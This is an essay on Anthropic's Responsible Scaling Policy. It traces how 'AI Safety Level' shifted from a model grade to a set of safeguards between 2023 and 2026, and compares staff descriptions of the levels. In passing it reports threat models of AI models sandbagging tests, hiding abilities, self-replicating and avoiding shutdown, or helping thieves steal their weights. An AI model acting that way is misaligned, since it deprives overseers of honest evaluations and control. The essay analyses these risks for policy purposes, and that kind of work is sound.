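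The new safeguards had little effect on ordinary refusals, as expected of such a narrow measure. In Anthropic's tests on a large set of requests that broke its rules, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the safeguards and 98.76% of the time with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful answer about biology.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a second person's approval, which expired after a limited time. Work computers would run only approved software. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights take up a great deal of space, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, and the security team would have a better chance of noticing. The standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states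 that single out Anthropic for attack.

None of these measures made Opus 4 more or less intelligent. Anthropic exempted some vetted organisations from certain classifiers, and they used the same model as everyone else. This counts against reading the ASL as a scale of general intelligence, because a score on such a scale would have to belong to the model itself. The intelligence reading has some support, because Anthropic tests models with their safety training removed, so the abilities it compares with the thresholds are the model's own. But the ASL is the company's response to those results, and the policy allows Anthropic to release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs.

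### How a level can fall

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined the levels by how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which is roughly what people could do without advanced AI. A footnote therefore allowed a model's level to fall if outside defences improved. For example, if every company selling made-to-order DNA learned to spot and refuse orders for dangerous sequences, a model that could tell a novice what to order would be much less useful to an attacker. It might then need only ASL-2 instead of ASL-3.

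Under the footnote, a model's level could also fall if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, since the model would then add less to what an attacker could already learn. Anthropic excluded information that spread through other companies' language models, because otherwise each developer could use the others' dangerous models to excuse its own.

Version 2.2 narrowed the second route. For CBRN-3, testers were to compare what people could achieve with the model against what they could have achieved with the online resources of 2023, so information that spread after that year would not lower the score. Anthropic still considered outside defences, and justified the ASL-3 requirement partly by saying that it saw no clear reason to expect them to improve enough to offset the danger. It also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without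 equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world, since its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

A measure of general intelligence should change only when the model changes or when someone corrects an earlier estimate of what the model can do. If further tests had cleared Opus 4 and returned it to ASL-2, that would have been such a correction. But the level a model needs can also change for other reasons. Better DNA screening or a careless competitor could lower it, even if the model and estimates of its abilities stayed the same. Adding a new threshold could raise it for a model that Anthropic finished training months earlier.

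## What Anthropic's written policy said, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It changed what "AI Safety Level" refers to in October 2024 and again in February 2026, each time moving the term further from a scale of intelligence. People who learned about the levels from the first version had more reason to read them as a scale of intelligence than people who started with a later version.

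### Version 1.0: one number for measures, models and the company

The best evidence in version 1.0 against the intelligence reading is the footnote in which Anthropic gave safety measures as the primary meaning of "ASL-N". But the footnote is attached to a sentence that defines ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe", though they show early signs of the abilities that could cause one. The same page therefore uses "ASL-2" for both a kind of model and a set of safety measures.

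Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic mostly applied the number to models, classifying Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It also applied the number to labs, including itself. The ASL-2 row of the summary table includes the words "our current safety level", and a passage on outside audits refers to the harm that "an ASL-4 lab" could do to others, much as people speak of a BSL-4 lab.

The footnote also defines an "ASL-3 model" as one with abilities that call for ASL-3 measures and none that call for ASL-4. A model qualified for the ASL-3 band if it seriously raised the risk of misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help, and skill at anything else made no difference. But because the definition puts each model in a single band and the bands have an order, a newcomer could easily take a higher band to mean a more intelligent model.

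Anthropic wanted ASL-3 to describe a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", including any that safety training stopped it from using. A thief could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train, so the training was unlikely to affect whether a model qualified as ASL-3. In this respect ASL-3 resembled a measure of intelligence, but only knowledge and abilities that could lead to catastrophe counted. Going by this passage, the ASL number is a rough grade of dangerous ability, which falls somewhere between the two readings.

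In another footnote, Anthropic defined "scaling" as broadly increasing the "capabilities and intelligence" of AI systems, through more computing power or better algorithms. By this definition, a Responsible Scaling Policy is a policy for responsibly making AI more intelligent. Anthropic attached the footnote to its main promise, which was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements of "the corresponding ASL". A reader who applies this definition to the promise gets a simple picture in which the ASL rises with intelligence.

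Anthropic promised to have safeguards ready before the dangers arrived. It expected growing intelligence to bring those dangers, but it didn't define the levels by intelligence. It also expected models with higher ASLs to have more powerful beneficial uses, perhaps including preventing catastrophes. This was a prediction that higher ASLs and more powerful uses would tend to go together, so it supports treating a model's ASL as evidence of its ability more than as a measure of it.

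### Spacing the tests by computing power

In Version 1.0, the rules on when to test came closest to putting the levels on a single scale. Anthropic committed to testing a model for the next level's dangers every three months, and also each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the computation it would have taken to train the model without improvements in technique. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, a model trained with that method has an effective compute of twice the computation it actually used. Anthropic tracked effective compute through the model's performance, such as how well it predicted unseen text.

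A model might become dangerous between one test and the next, so the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so that the alarm goes off at 100. In the worst case, a model takes the test at 99 units and passes as safe. Its next test comes at four times that, or 396 units. The alarm goes off, and the model is still about a third below the danger point, which leaves some room for training to continue while staff carry out the tests. The margin is the buffer divided by the interval:

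$$\frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

Effective compute can thus grow by at least another 50% before the model becomes dangerous. A threefold buffer would have been too small, because the alarm would go off at 200 units, and a model that passed at 199 would not be tested again until 796, well past the danger point of 600.

This arrangement treats the next ASL as a point further along a line of general performance, at some multiple of the model's current effective compute, much as a scale of intelligence would. But it is only reliable if dangerous abilities appear at a predictable point on that line, and Anthropic's first year of testing gave little reason to think its staff could find that point. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with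 confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

The next version of the policy kept the fourfold interval but dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the gap between current models and a threshold should be. More effective compute brought a model closer to the next level, but nobody could say how close it was.

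### The 2023 sketch of ASL-4

The idea that ASL-4 means near-AGI has its best support in a short passage near the end of version 1.0, where Anthropic guessed at what ASL-4 would involve. It listed three developments and expected one or more of them:

- AI models have become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, where before they were only a significant contributor. A related criterion might be that releasing the system without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.
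- A model can clearly copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down in the real world indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort.
- A model's weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development programme that got hold of them.

Anthropic summed up an ASL-4 system as "more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern", but not "across the board", and said it would lack some of the features it needed to survive for long against concerted human resistance. Without these qualifications, the description could suggest a superhuman machine.

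This qualification matters for the comparison with AGI because AGI requires breadth. An AI that surpassed every virologist and hacker but could not run a small office would fit the summary without being AGI on any definition that requires competence at most intellectual work. An AI that did every mental task about as well as a typical person, and surpassed the experts at none, would be AGI on Shane Legg's definition. It would not fit the summary, although thousands of copies working together might still bring about one of the three developments.

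The first development, AI becoming the main source of risk in cybersecurity, isn't a property of a single model, because it also depends on how large the other sources are. If the police broke up the leading gangs of human hackers, AI's share of the remaining risk would rise even if no model had improved.

Anthropic expected levels beyond ASL-4. It left them undefined, but suggested that they might cover an AI that people could not get rid of even with a sustained joint effort, or one that could do all of science without human help. Automating all of science is close to what many people mean by AGI or transformative AI, so the 2023 sketch put at least some such systems past ASL-4. ASL-4 was "near" AGI in the loose sense that it was the last level Anthropic sketched before those systems. But the sketch gives no distance between the levels, so "near" could mean a small improvement or several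 generations of models.

Anthropic also made ASL-4 sound like a new kind of mind when it warned that accurate tests for that level might be hard to design. It said that a misaligned model at ASL-4, one with goals its developers did not intend, might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests.

The same pages also sketch the safeguards for ASL-4. Stealing the model should be prohibitively expensive, even for a state helped by many employees and the model itself. Anthropic would need to make a positive case that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures, and outside auditors would verify all of this. A reader who started with this list would take ASL-4 to mean a very secure way of running an AI company.

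Anthropic called its guesses about the higher levels so speculative that they would probably look little like the final version.

### Version 2.0: safeguards only

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the main ambiguity by using "ASL" only for groups of safeguards and a separate term, "capability threshold", for the abilities that call for them. It made the change so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of "broad model categories". Crossing a single threshold could move a model up two levels at once. Anthropic also removed the policy's definition of scaling as an increase in intelligence.

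Some abilities had no threshold. Anthropic recognised in a footnote that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Greater persuasiveness alone would therefore not have required a higher ASL.

Someone who read only the glossary and opening summary of version 2.0 could still think that a model's general capability determines how much protection it needs. In the glossary, higher ASLs correspond to stronger measures "required for more capable models", and in the summary, the thresholds are a way to tell when a model has become "sufficiently advanced" to need stronger protection. Neither phrase specifies which capabilities are meant.

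An emergency rule went further than these phrases. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not provide, the company would pause training of any other model with equal or greater effective compute until the security was in place. The rule thus treated the second model as needing the same protection before anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities. This is close to the assumption behind the intelligence reading, that a more capable model never needs a lower level.

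By this time, though, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute only in fields relevant to the thresholds, so the comparison didn't cover general ability. The rule was also a precaution, because training a dangerous model without proper security could do far more harm than delaying a harmless one. A company can sensibly adopt such a rule without believing that it always holds.

### From autonomy threshold to checkpoint

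Version 2.0 also changed how much autonomy a model could have at ASL-2. In version 1.0, early signs that a model could replicate and survive without human help were enough for ASL-3. Anthropic planned to test for these signs with tasks that would take a competent human expert about two to eight hours. Its five placeholder examples included planting a hidden behaviour in another language model and adding a feature to a popular open-source web tool.

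A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic set this bar low on purpose. A model that succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of passing it, but Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably make such a model much more reliable without difficulty.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own, the company would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but that ability alone would no longer require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed the level of autonomy it had first considered did not require ASL-3. It still aimed to have ASL-3 security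 ready, or nearly ready, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

A hypothetical model that could pass most of the autonomy tasks but was no help with weapons would have been an ASL-3 model on October 14, 2024, but would have needed only ASL-2 on October 15, when version 2.0 took effect. Only Anthropic's view of how dangerous those abilities were had changed, and that should not affect a measure of general intelligence.

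Anthropic's policy stopped requiring ASL-3 for a model just because it could do hours of varied computer work without help, but still required it for one that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Doing such computer work is closer to most people's idea of general intelligence than knowing how to culture a pathogen. Anthropic did add a threshold for automating AI research, which takes a more advanced form of the same skill at computer work, so that skill could still eventually require stronger safeguards.

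### The promise that version 2.1 dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level before training any model of the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025. Anthropic explained in the changelog that keeping the promise would add needless complexity, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

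Anthropic's reason is also one of the clearest arguments in any version of the policy against reading ASLs as a scale of general intelligence. Under the old promise, ASL-4 was a stage that AI models would reach, with its own set of dangers. But models could become dangerously good at biology in one year, at cyberattacks the next and at automating research three years after that. AI would then reach ASL-4 at no single moment, and the term would have no clear meaning until someone specified the danger.

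Dropping the promise weakened a commitment, and critics can make a reasonable case against it. Outsiders could have checked the old promise by seeing whether Anthropic published its definition of ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The promise also guarded against the temptation to avoid inconvenient rules, since a company that writes the rules for a dangerous model after building it knows which ones would be inconvenient. The timing strengthens the critics' case, because Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 within two months of the change.

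The loss was smaller than it first appears. Version 2.1 added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, and split the existing threshold for research automation in two. Staff therefore had written definitions to compare Claude Opus 4 with when they ruled out ASL-4. Anthropic also undertook to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. This commitment was weaker than the earlier one, which set the deadline one level ahead, but it still set a deadline.

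Anthropic's reason doesn't fully justify the change. The company could have promised to define each field's next threshold in advance, for example by setting a further biological threshold before training a model that reached CBRN-4. That would have kept the early warning without assuming that different dangers arrive together.

Version 2.1 also made the numbers harder to follow, because the thresholds now had numbers of their own.

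| Threshold | Safeguards in version 2.1 |
|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | ASL-4 deployment and security expected |
| AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security |
| AI R&D-5 | at least ASL-4 security |

The threshold and ASL numbers match for weapons but are one step apart for AI research. Anthropic did not explain the difference in the changelog. The AI R&D-4 threshold required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. When Anthropic had trouble ruling out AI R&D-4 in February 2026, a reader could easily have taken the 4 to mean that its newest models were close to ASL-4.

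Anthropic could also change what a level required. In version 2.2, of May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding theft by sophisticated insiders and by any employee working for a foreign state. The standard had previously excluded explicitly only the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing one made little difference to the risk. ASL-3 security then required slightly less protection than before, so the number's meaning is not fixed even when it is read as a measure of safeguards.

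### ASLs since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the old policy, it committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. In the new one, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

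The recommendations no longer use AI Safety Levels. They call for a developer to make a strong argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, and describe what the argument would probably have to cover. According to Appendix B of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic still uses "ASL" to describe and distinguish the protections on existing models. For future levels of ability, it found a specific list of controls too rigid, so it now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address. Anthropic has included an appendix called "Notes on ASLs" since version 3.0, and the changelog records no change since then to what an ASL is.

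The thresholds in version 3.4 have names instead of numbers. "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" is the rough successor to CBRN-4, for which Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4. The company now plans protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security roughly in line with "RAND SL4". That level belongs to a separate scale for protecting model weights, developed by the research organisation RAND, and readers could easily mistake it for ASL-4.

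Anthropic's policy never included a finished list of safeguards for ASL-4. In 2023, the description of ASL-4 was a guess. In 2025, ASL-4 was a requirement that Anthropic planned to describe later, and by 2026 the company had stopped defining future levels this way. People who claim that ASL-4 means near-AGI assign a precise place on a scale of intelligence to a level that Anthropic never finished defining.

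Anthropic has used the remaining levels as Appendix B describes. Its first Risk Report under the new policy, a public assessment of the dangers from its models, attaches the numbers to protections in a section headed "ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows the kind of argument that has replaced fixed levels. Its case on misaligned models rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a single number could not sum them up.

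Anthropic has also started to give dangerous ability its own label. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the underlying model's chemical and biological abilities as "CB-1", leaving "ASL" to describe protections. Laboratories similarly distinguish an organism's risk group from the biosafety level of the work.

Version 3.0 revived the argument about weakened commitments. GovAI was concerned that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. They wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it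 might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Both comments are about the 2026 rewrite, and their defence of it does not apply well to the promise that Anthropic dropped in 2025. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, but defining the next level in advance only takes some staff time, so Anthropic could have kept that promise whatever other developers did.

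The table sets out what "ASL" named in each version and which reading the wording favoured.

| Version | In force from | What "ASL" named | Reading the wording favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | mainly safety measures, but also models, their abilities and the company | safeguard reading in a footnote, intelligence reading in much of the text |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | groups of safeguards | safeguard reading, with some leftover wording about "more capable models" |
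| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | groups of safeguards | safeguard reading, though the numbered thresholds invited confusion |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | groups of safeguards, with a narrower ASL-3 security standard | safeguard reading, with the same confusing numbers |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 24, 2026 (3.4 from July 8, 2026) | protections on existing models only | safeguard reading |

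## How Anthropic staff explained the levels in speech and essays

Many people probably first heard of AI Safety Levels in an interview with someone from Anthropic, not from the policy. Much like the policy, staff mostly defined a level by the harm a model could do or help someone do. But they often explained that harm in terms of how "smart" the model was, and one of them matched the levels to stages of general ability.

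### Dates and red lines, spring 2024

In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought ASL-3 could arrive that year or the next, and ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028. He described ASL-4 by its dangers, saying that AI might greatly strengthen the military capabilities of a country such as North Korea, China or Russia, and that models might come close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild". This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able…*, a short summary of the interview, notes that he used the biosafety levels of virology laboratories as an analogy.

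This description of ASL-4 doesn't mention general intelligence. But Amodei's dates give some support to reading the levels as a scale of intelligence, because they make ASL-4 a stage that AI will reach. He based the dates on his habit of thinking "in exponentials", which means extending the trend of AI progress as a whole.

Nick Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's models, explained the policy at length to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded on May 30, 2024. He noted that designing the policy was not his job. He called the levels "different levels of risk that a model might have", which doesn't exactly match the reading of them as sets of safeguards or the reading of them as degrees of intelligence.

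Joseph called the dangerous abilities at each level "red lines". Staff test for easier abilities, which he called "yellow lines", as an early warning. If a model crosses the yellow lines, staff have to put the stronger precautions in place unless the model is still clearly incapable of the red-line abilities, in which case they might go to the board and propose better tests.

Joseph liked that the policy separates whether an AI is dangerous from what to do about it. Sceptics often object to precautions because "the models aren't that smart". A company can answer that it will take the precautions only if tests show that a model can do particular dangerous things, and the two sides can agree on that without settling how smart the models are. This counts against the intelligence reading, because the policy would lose that advantage if its levels measured how smart the models were.

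The host, Rob Wiblin, asked what ASL-4 might look like. Joseph suggested stronger versions of the ASL-3 dangers, and perhaps models that greatly speed up AI research. He said Anthropic was putting off defining the level partly because people have long claimed that "once you have this capability, it will be AGI". For example, people once expected a machine that solved chess to be as smart as a human. His warning also applies to the claim that ASL-4 means near-AGI, because an ability that looks in advance like a sign of human-level intelligence may not be one.

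Other remarks by Joseph, however, support reading the levels as a scale of general intelligence. The policy then required new tests whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, and he said a jump of that size gives staff a "visceral sense of how much smarter a model seems". Anthropic therefore spaced its safety tests partly by a general impression of intelligence. He also spoke of what happens when "we get to ASL-3", and said that someone from the safety teams asked him about once a week when that would be. They were preparing safeguards, but their deadline was when a model became capable enough to need them.

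### Bowman's three chapters

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, made the most explicit link between the levels and general ability in his September 2024 essay *The Checklist*. The essay lists what he thought the company had to achieve for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He wrote that this was his own view, that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few of its major points.

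Bowman defined transformative AI (TAI) roughly as AI that could replace people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. He divided the future into three chapters based on whether Anthropic's best models had reached TAI.

| Chapter | Anthropic's best models | AI Safety Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | not yet TAI | ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps the early stages of ASL-4 |
| 2. Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework | starting to qualify as TAI, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | solidly ASL-4 |
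| 3. Life after TAI | broadly superhuman | ASL-5 |

Elsewhere in the essay, Bowman wrote that ASL-4 roughly covers "near-human-level autonomy" and misuse that could plausibly be catastrophic. This is among the strongest quotations for the view that ASL-4 means near-AGI.

The mapping is looser than that phrase suggests. ASL-4 begins before TAI and continues after it, so a model at ASL-4 may or may not be able to replace remote workers. ASL-2 and ASL-3 are both in the first chapter, and Bowman did not say how models at those levels differ in general ability.

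Bowman also said he was assuming that "risk levels and capability levels track each other in a relatively predictable way". He added that this was not guaranteed, because the levels are defined by how much protection a model warrants. He took his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

Bowman's definitions suggest one way the mapping could fail. An AI that can replace AI researchers might speed up AI research so much that every major government would want to steal it. He expected ASL-4 security to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, which might not be enough to protect such a system. The first TAI might then need ASL-5 security, even if it were no more intelligent than he had supposed.

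A model of a given ability might also need less protection from its developer if society's defences improved. Bowman wanted Anthropic to help strengthen those defences, for example by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and he thought this work could count towards the case that a system is safe.

Bowman also used the numbers for safeguards. He described ASL-3 security as fairly close to good industry practice. He thought ASL-4 security was roughly the most that Anthropic could put in place without seriously hampering its own research and products. His essay therefore supports defining the levels by safeguards and using a model's general intelligence to forecast which safeguards it will need.

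### Amodei's longest explanation

Amodei gave a much fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic had restricted "ASL" to sets of safeguards a few weeks earlier, but Amodei still applied the term to models, saying that "today's models are what's called ASL-2".

He began with the two dangers the policy was meant to address, catastrophic misuse and AI systems acting on their own. His argument about misuse depends on intelligence. He said that few people are both highly educated and eager to kill large numbers of others, partly because someone with a doctorate and a well-paid job has a lot to lose. He worried that AI, as "a much more intelligent agent", could break that correlation, because people who wanted to do terrible things would no longer need to be clever or educated themselves.

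He then went through the levels. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose neither danger, and he described the others as follows.

| Level | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | no meaningful help with CBRN weapons beyond what a search engine gives | cannot copy itself without human help |
| ASL-3 | makes non-state attackers more capable | not yet autonomous |
| ASL-4 | makes knowledgeable states more capable, or becomes the main source of the risk | speeds up AI research to some extent |
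| ASL-5 | could surpass humanity at any of these tasks | could surpass humanity at any of these tasks |

Amodei said that ASL-2 models were "simply not smart enough" for the harms in their row. He was talking about particular tasks, but "smart" suggests that the models lacked general intelligence rather than specialist knowledge. His explanation partly supports this reading. He conceded that the models sometimes gave information that a search engine would not, but said that nobody could combine it into a complete and dangerous plan. Keeping a long project coherent is a fairly general skill, useful in ordinary office work as well as in planning an attack.

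Amodei defined ASL-3 differently, by who would gain from the model. He said that states can already do many of these destructive things, while terrorists and other non-state groups cannot. An ASL-3 model would help close that gap. This threshold depends on what attackers can do without AI as well as on what the model can do, so it fits poorly on a scale of intelligence. Amodei then described the safeguards, which were filters on a few dangerous subjects and security good enough to stop non-state groups from stealing the model. He later told Fridman that ASL-3 was "primarily about security and about filters", which is close to the safeguard reading.

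Amodei returned to intelligence when he described ASL-4. He expected models at that level to be "smart enough that they might sandbag tests", or deliberately perform badly to hide what they can do. Developers could then no longer rely on questioning a model and would need other evidence, for example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

Sandbagging requires both intelligence and a reason to hide one's abilities, so a very intelligent model with no such reason would take the tests honestly. Amodei brought it up because it changes which safeguards would work, though his remark, like the 2023 policy, makes ASL-4 sound like a new kind of mind. When Fridman suggested that the bad actors at ASL-3 would be humans, Amodei agreed and said that at ASL-4 they would be humans and the models themselves.

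His description of ASL-5 supports the intelligence reading best. Such models, he said, "could exceed humanity in their ability to do any of these tasks". "These tasks" were the dangerous ones he had been discussing, such as making weapons and operating without human control. Without that limit, the statement would be a definition of superintelligence. But the limit matters less than it would at a lower level, because he had named AI research as the test of autonomy, and it is hard to imagine a system that surpasses all of humanity at AI research but is mediocre at most other intellectual work.

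### PhD-level models at ASL-2

In the same conversation with Fridman, Amodei also described general ability in terms of educational levels. He said AI models had been at about the level of a high-school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and were starting to reach PhD level, though he admitted that one could quibble about which tasks this applied to. Extending that trend, he thought the very powerful systems he had in mind might arrive by 2026 or 2027.

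Anthropic's models stayed at ASL-2 throughout the step from undergraduate to PhD level. Amodei also cited SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks. The best score was 3% or 4% at the start of 2024, and ten months later Anthropic's newest model scored about 50%. The company's AI Safety Level did not change in that time either. If Amodei thought of the levels as a scale of general intelligence, the scale did not reflect what he considered an enormous improvement.

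Amodei told Fridman that he would not be surprised to reach ASL-3 in 2025 and would be "very, very surprised" if it took until 2030. Anthropic released a model under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but never announced that the model had the abilities Amodei had described. The release therefore bears out his forecast only if the forecast was about the protections.

### "Can you go backwards?"

In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, said that AI was "at level two now", according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He asked at what level the danger becomes existential, how anyone would know when AI had reached level three, and whether it could then "go backwards" or would "only get worse".

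Amodei started with the analogy to biosafety levels, which he described as "how dangerous various pathogens are". That is closer to a description of risk groups, because it applies the number to the pathogen rather than to the safeguards against it. His description doesn't exactly support either reading of AI Safety Levels, but it makes it easy to read them as a scale of intelligence.

Amodei told Froman that the risks from ASL-2 systems were comparable to those of other technologies, while the risks at ASL-3 would be out of proportion to them. By following an ASL-3 model's instructions, an unskilled person could do destructive things that today take something like a PhD in virology. He estimated that the number of people able to do them could grow from tens of thousands to tens of millions. He thus measured ASL-3 by how many more people could cause a disaster, and he did not say how the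 model would perform at anything else.

Amodei never said whether a level can go backwards. Anthropic's 2023 policy had made clear that it can, at least for the level that a given model needs. If he had said yes and given an example about better defences, the audience would have learned that the level can fall while the model stays the same. Froman's words suggest that he pictured AI climbing a ladder, and nothing in Amodei's answer would have corrected him. Amodei also didn't answer the question about existential danger, so he may have lost track of a long question.

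The rest of the exchange doesn't fit the intelligence reading well. Amodei expected to make ASL-3 models safe by removing their ability to do a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks", without making them less useful to customers. That plan would make no sense if ASL-3 were a degree of general intelligence. He also said a model needs some intelligence to be safe, because it has to be "smart enough" to see through someone who claims to need help with virology coursework.

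When Froman turned to the benefits of AI, Amodei predicted models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners" in many fields, perhaps within two to four years. He was 70% or 80% confident. He did not give these models an ASL number.

### Kaplan and Mann after the first use of ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Perrigo that someone might try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible" with the model's help. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to lean towards caution and "work under the ASL-3 standard". He said explicitly that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky.

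Of all the wording in these interviews, Kaplan's most clearly supports the safeguard reading. A company can work under a standard without knowing exactly how dangerous its product is. Amodei's phrase "an ASL-3 model" doesn't allow for that uncertainty, because it makes ASL-3 a kind of model.

Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, went back to the older way of speaking that summer on *Lenny's Podcast*, a show about technology products. In the transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he says that the levels are an attempt to work out "for each level of model intelligence, what is the risk to society". No other staff member came as close to stating the intelligence reading in a single phrase. But Mann was describing how to estimate risk from intelligence, which is a separate quantity. Ranking models by intelligence would give the same order as ranking them by risk only if every rise in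 intelligence brought a rise in risk.

Mann then described the levels by how many people might die. ASL-3 meant "maybe a little bit risk of harm", ASL-4 a significant loss of life if someone misused the technology, and ASL-5 possible extinction, through misuse or because the AI pursued goals of its own. His account of ASL-3 was milder than the one his co-founder Amodei had given four months earlier, in which the risks were already very serious. Mann added that ASL-3 models gave "somewhat significant" help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, though he thought this help was small compared with what future models would offer.

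The interviewer later asked Mann how he would recognise superintelligence. He suggested an "economic Turing test", which an AI passes for a given job if an employer would choose to hire it without knowing it was a machine. AI would have to pass for enough jobs. Another sign would be the world economy growing by more than 10% a year, compared with about 3% at the time. Mann did not mention AI Safety Levels in his answer. Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* presents the same test as his way of knowing when AGI has arrived, which he thought likely by 2027 or 2028.

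### Simplification or expectation

The speakers may have talked about "smart" models to simplify for a lay audience. People speak more loosely than they write, and "not smart enough" is much easier to follow than an account of capability thresholds. Amodei's description of biosafety levels at CFR was plainly a simplification, and Mann covered three levels in a couple of sentences.

But the audience does not explain the pattern very well. If simplification were the main reason for tying the levels to general ability, Bowman's essay should have done so least, since he had the most expert readers and the most time to choose his words. Instead, he did so more systematically than anyone else. Amodei gave his careful definition of ASL-3, based on what attackers could already do, on a popular podcast.

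The other explanation is that Anthropic's staff expected danger and general ability to rise together. Bowman wrote this down as an assumption. Amodei told Fridman that AI models' power to solve problems and the risks they bring "are paired". At CFR he said that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they had observed that more computation and data make AI better at "all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board". Someone who believes that will expect dangerous abilities to improve along with the rest, and will find it natural to say that a model is not yet smart enough to be dangerous.

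Anthropic's staff expected models with greater general ability to reach higher AI Safety Levels, but they seem not to have treated the levels as a measure of that ability, because they used other measures when they discussed it. Amodei compared models to students and Nobel laureates, Mann discussed jobs and economic growth, and Bowman defined TAI before he matched it to any level.

The expectation therefore explains more of what they said than simplification does, though simplification probably explains their omissions. Bowman warned his readers in one sentence that risk and capability might diverge. Amodei and Mann gave no such warning, so their listeners could not easily tell a prediction about future models from a definition of the levels.

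## How other AI developers named their risk tiers

Most other AI developers chose names that are harder to mistake for degrees of intelligence than a bare number is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. Nine of them, including Anthropic, set capability thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic gave a model a single number covering every danger, but none of the other eight did this.

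### OpenAI's words for risk

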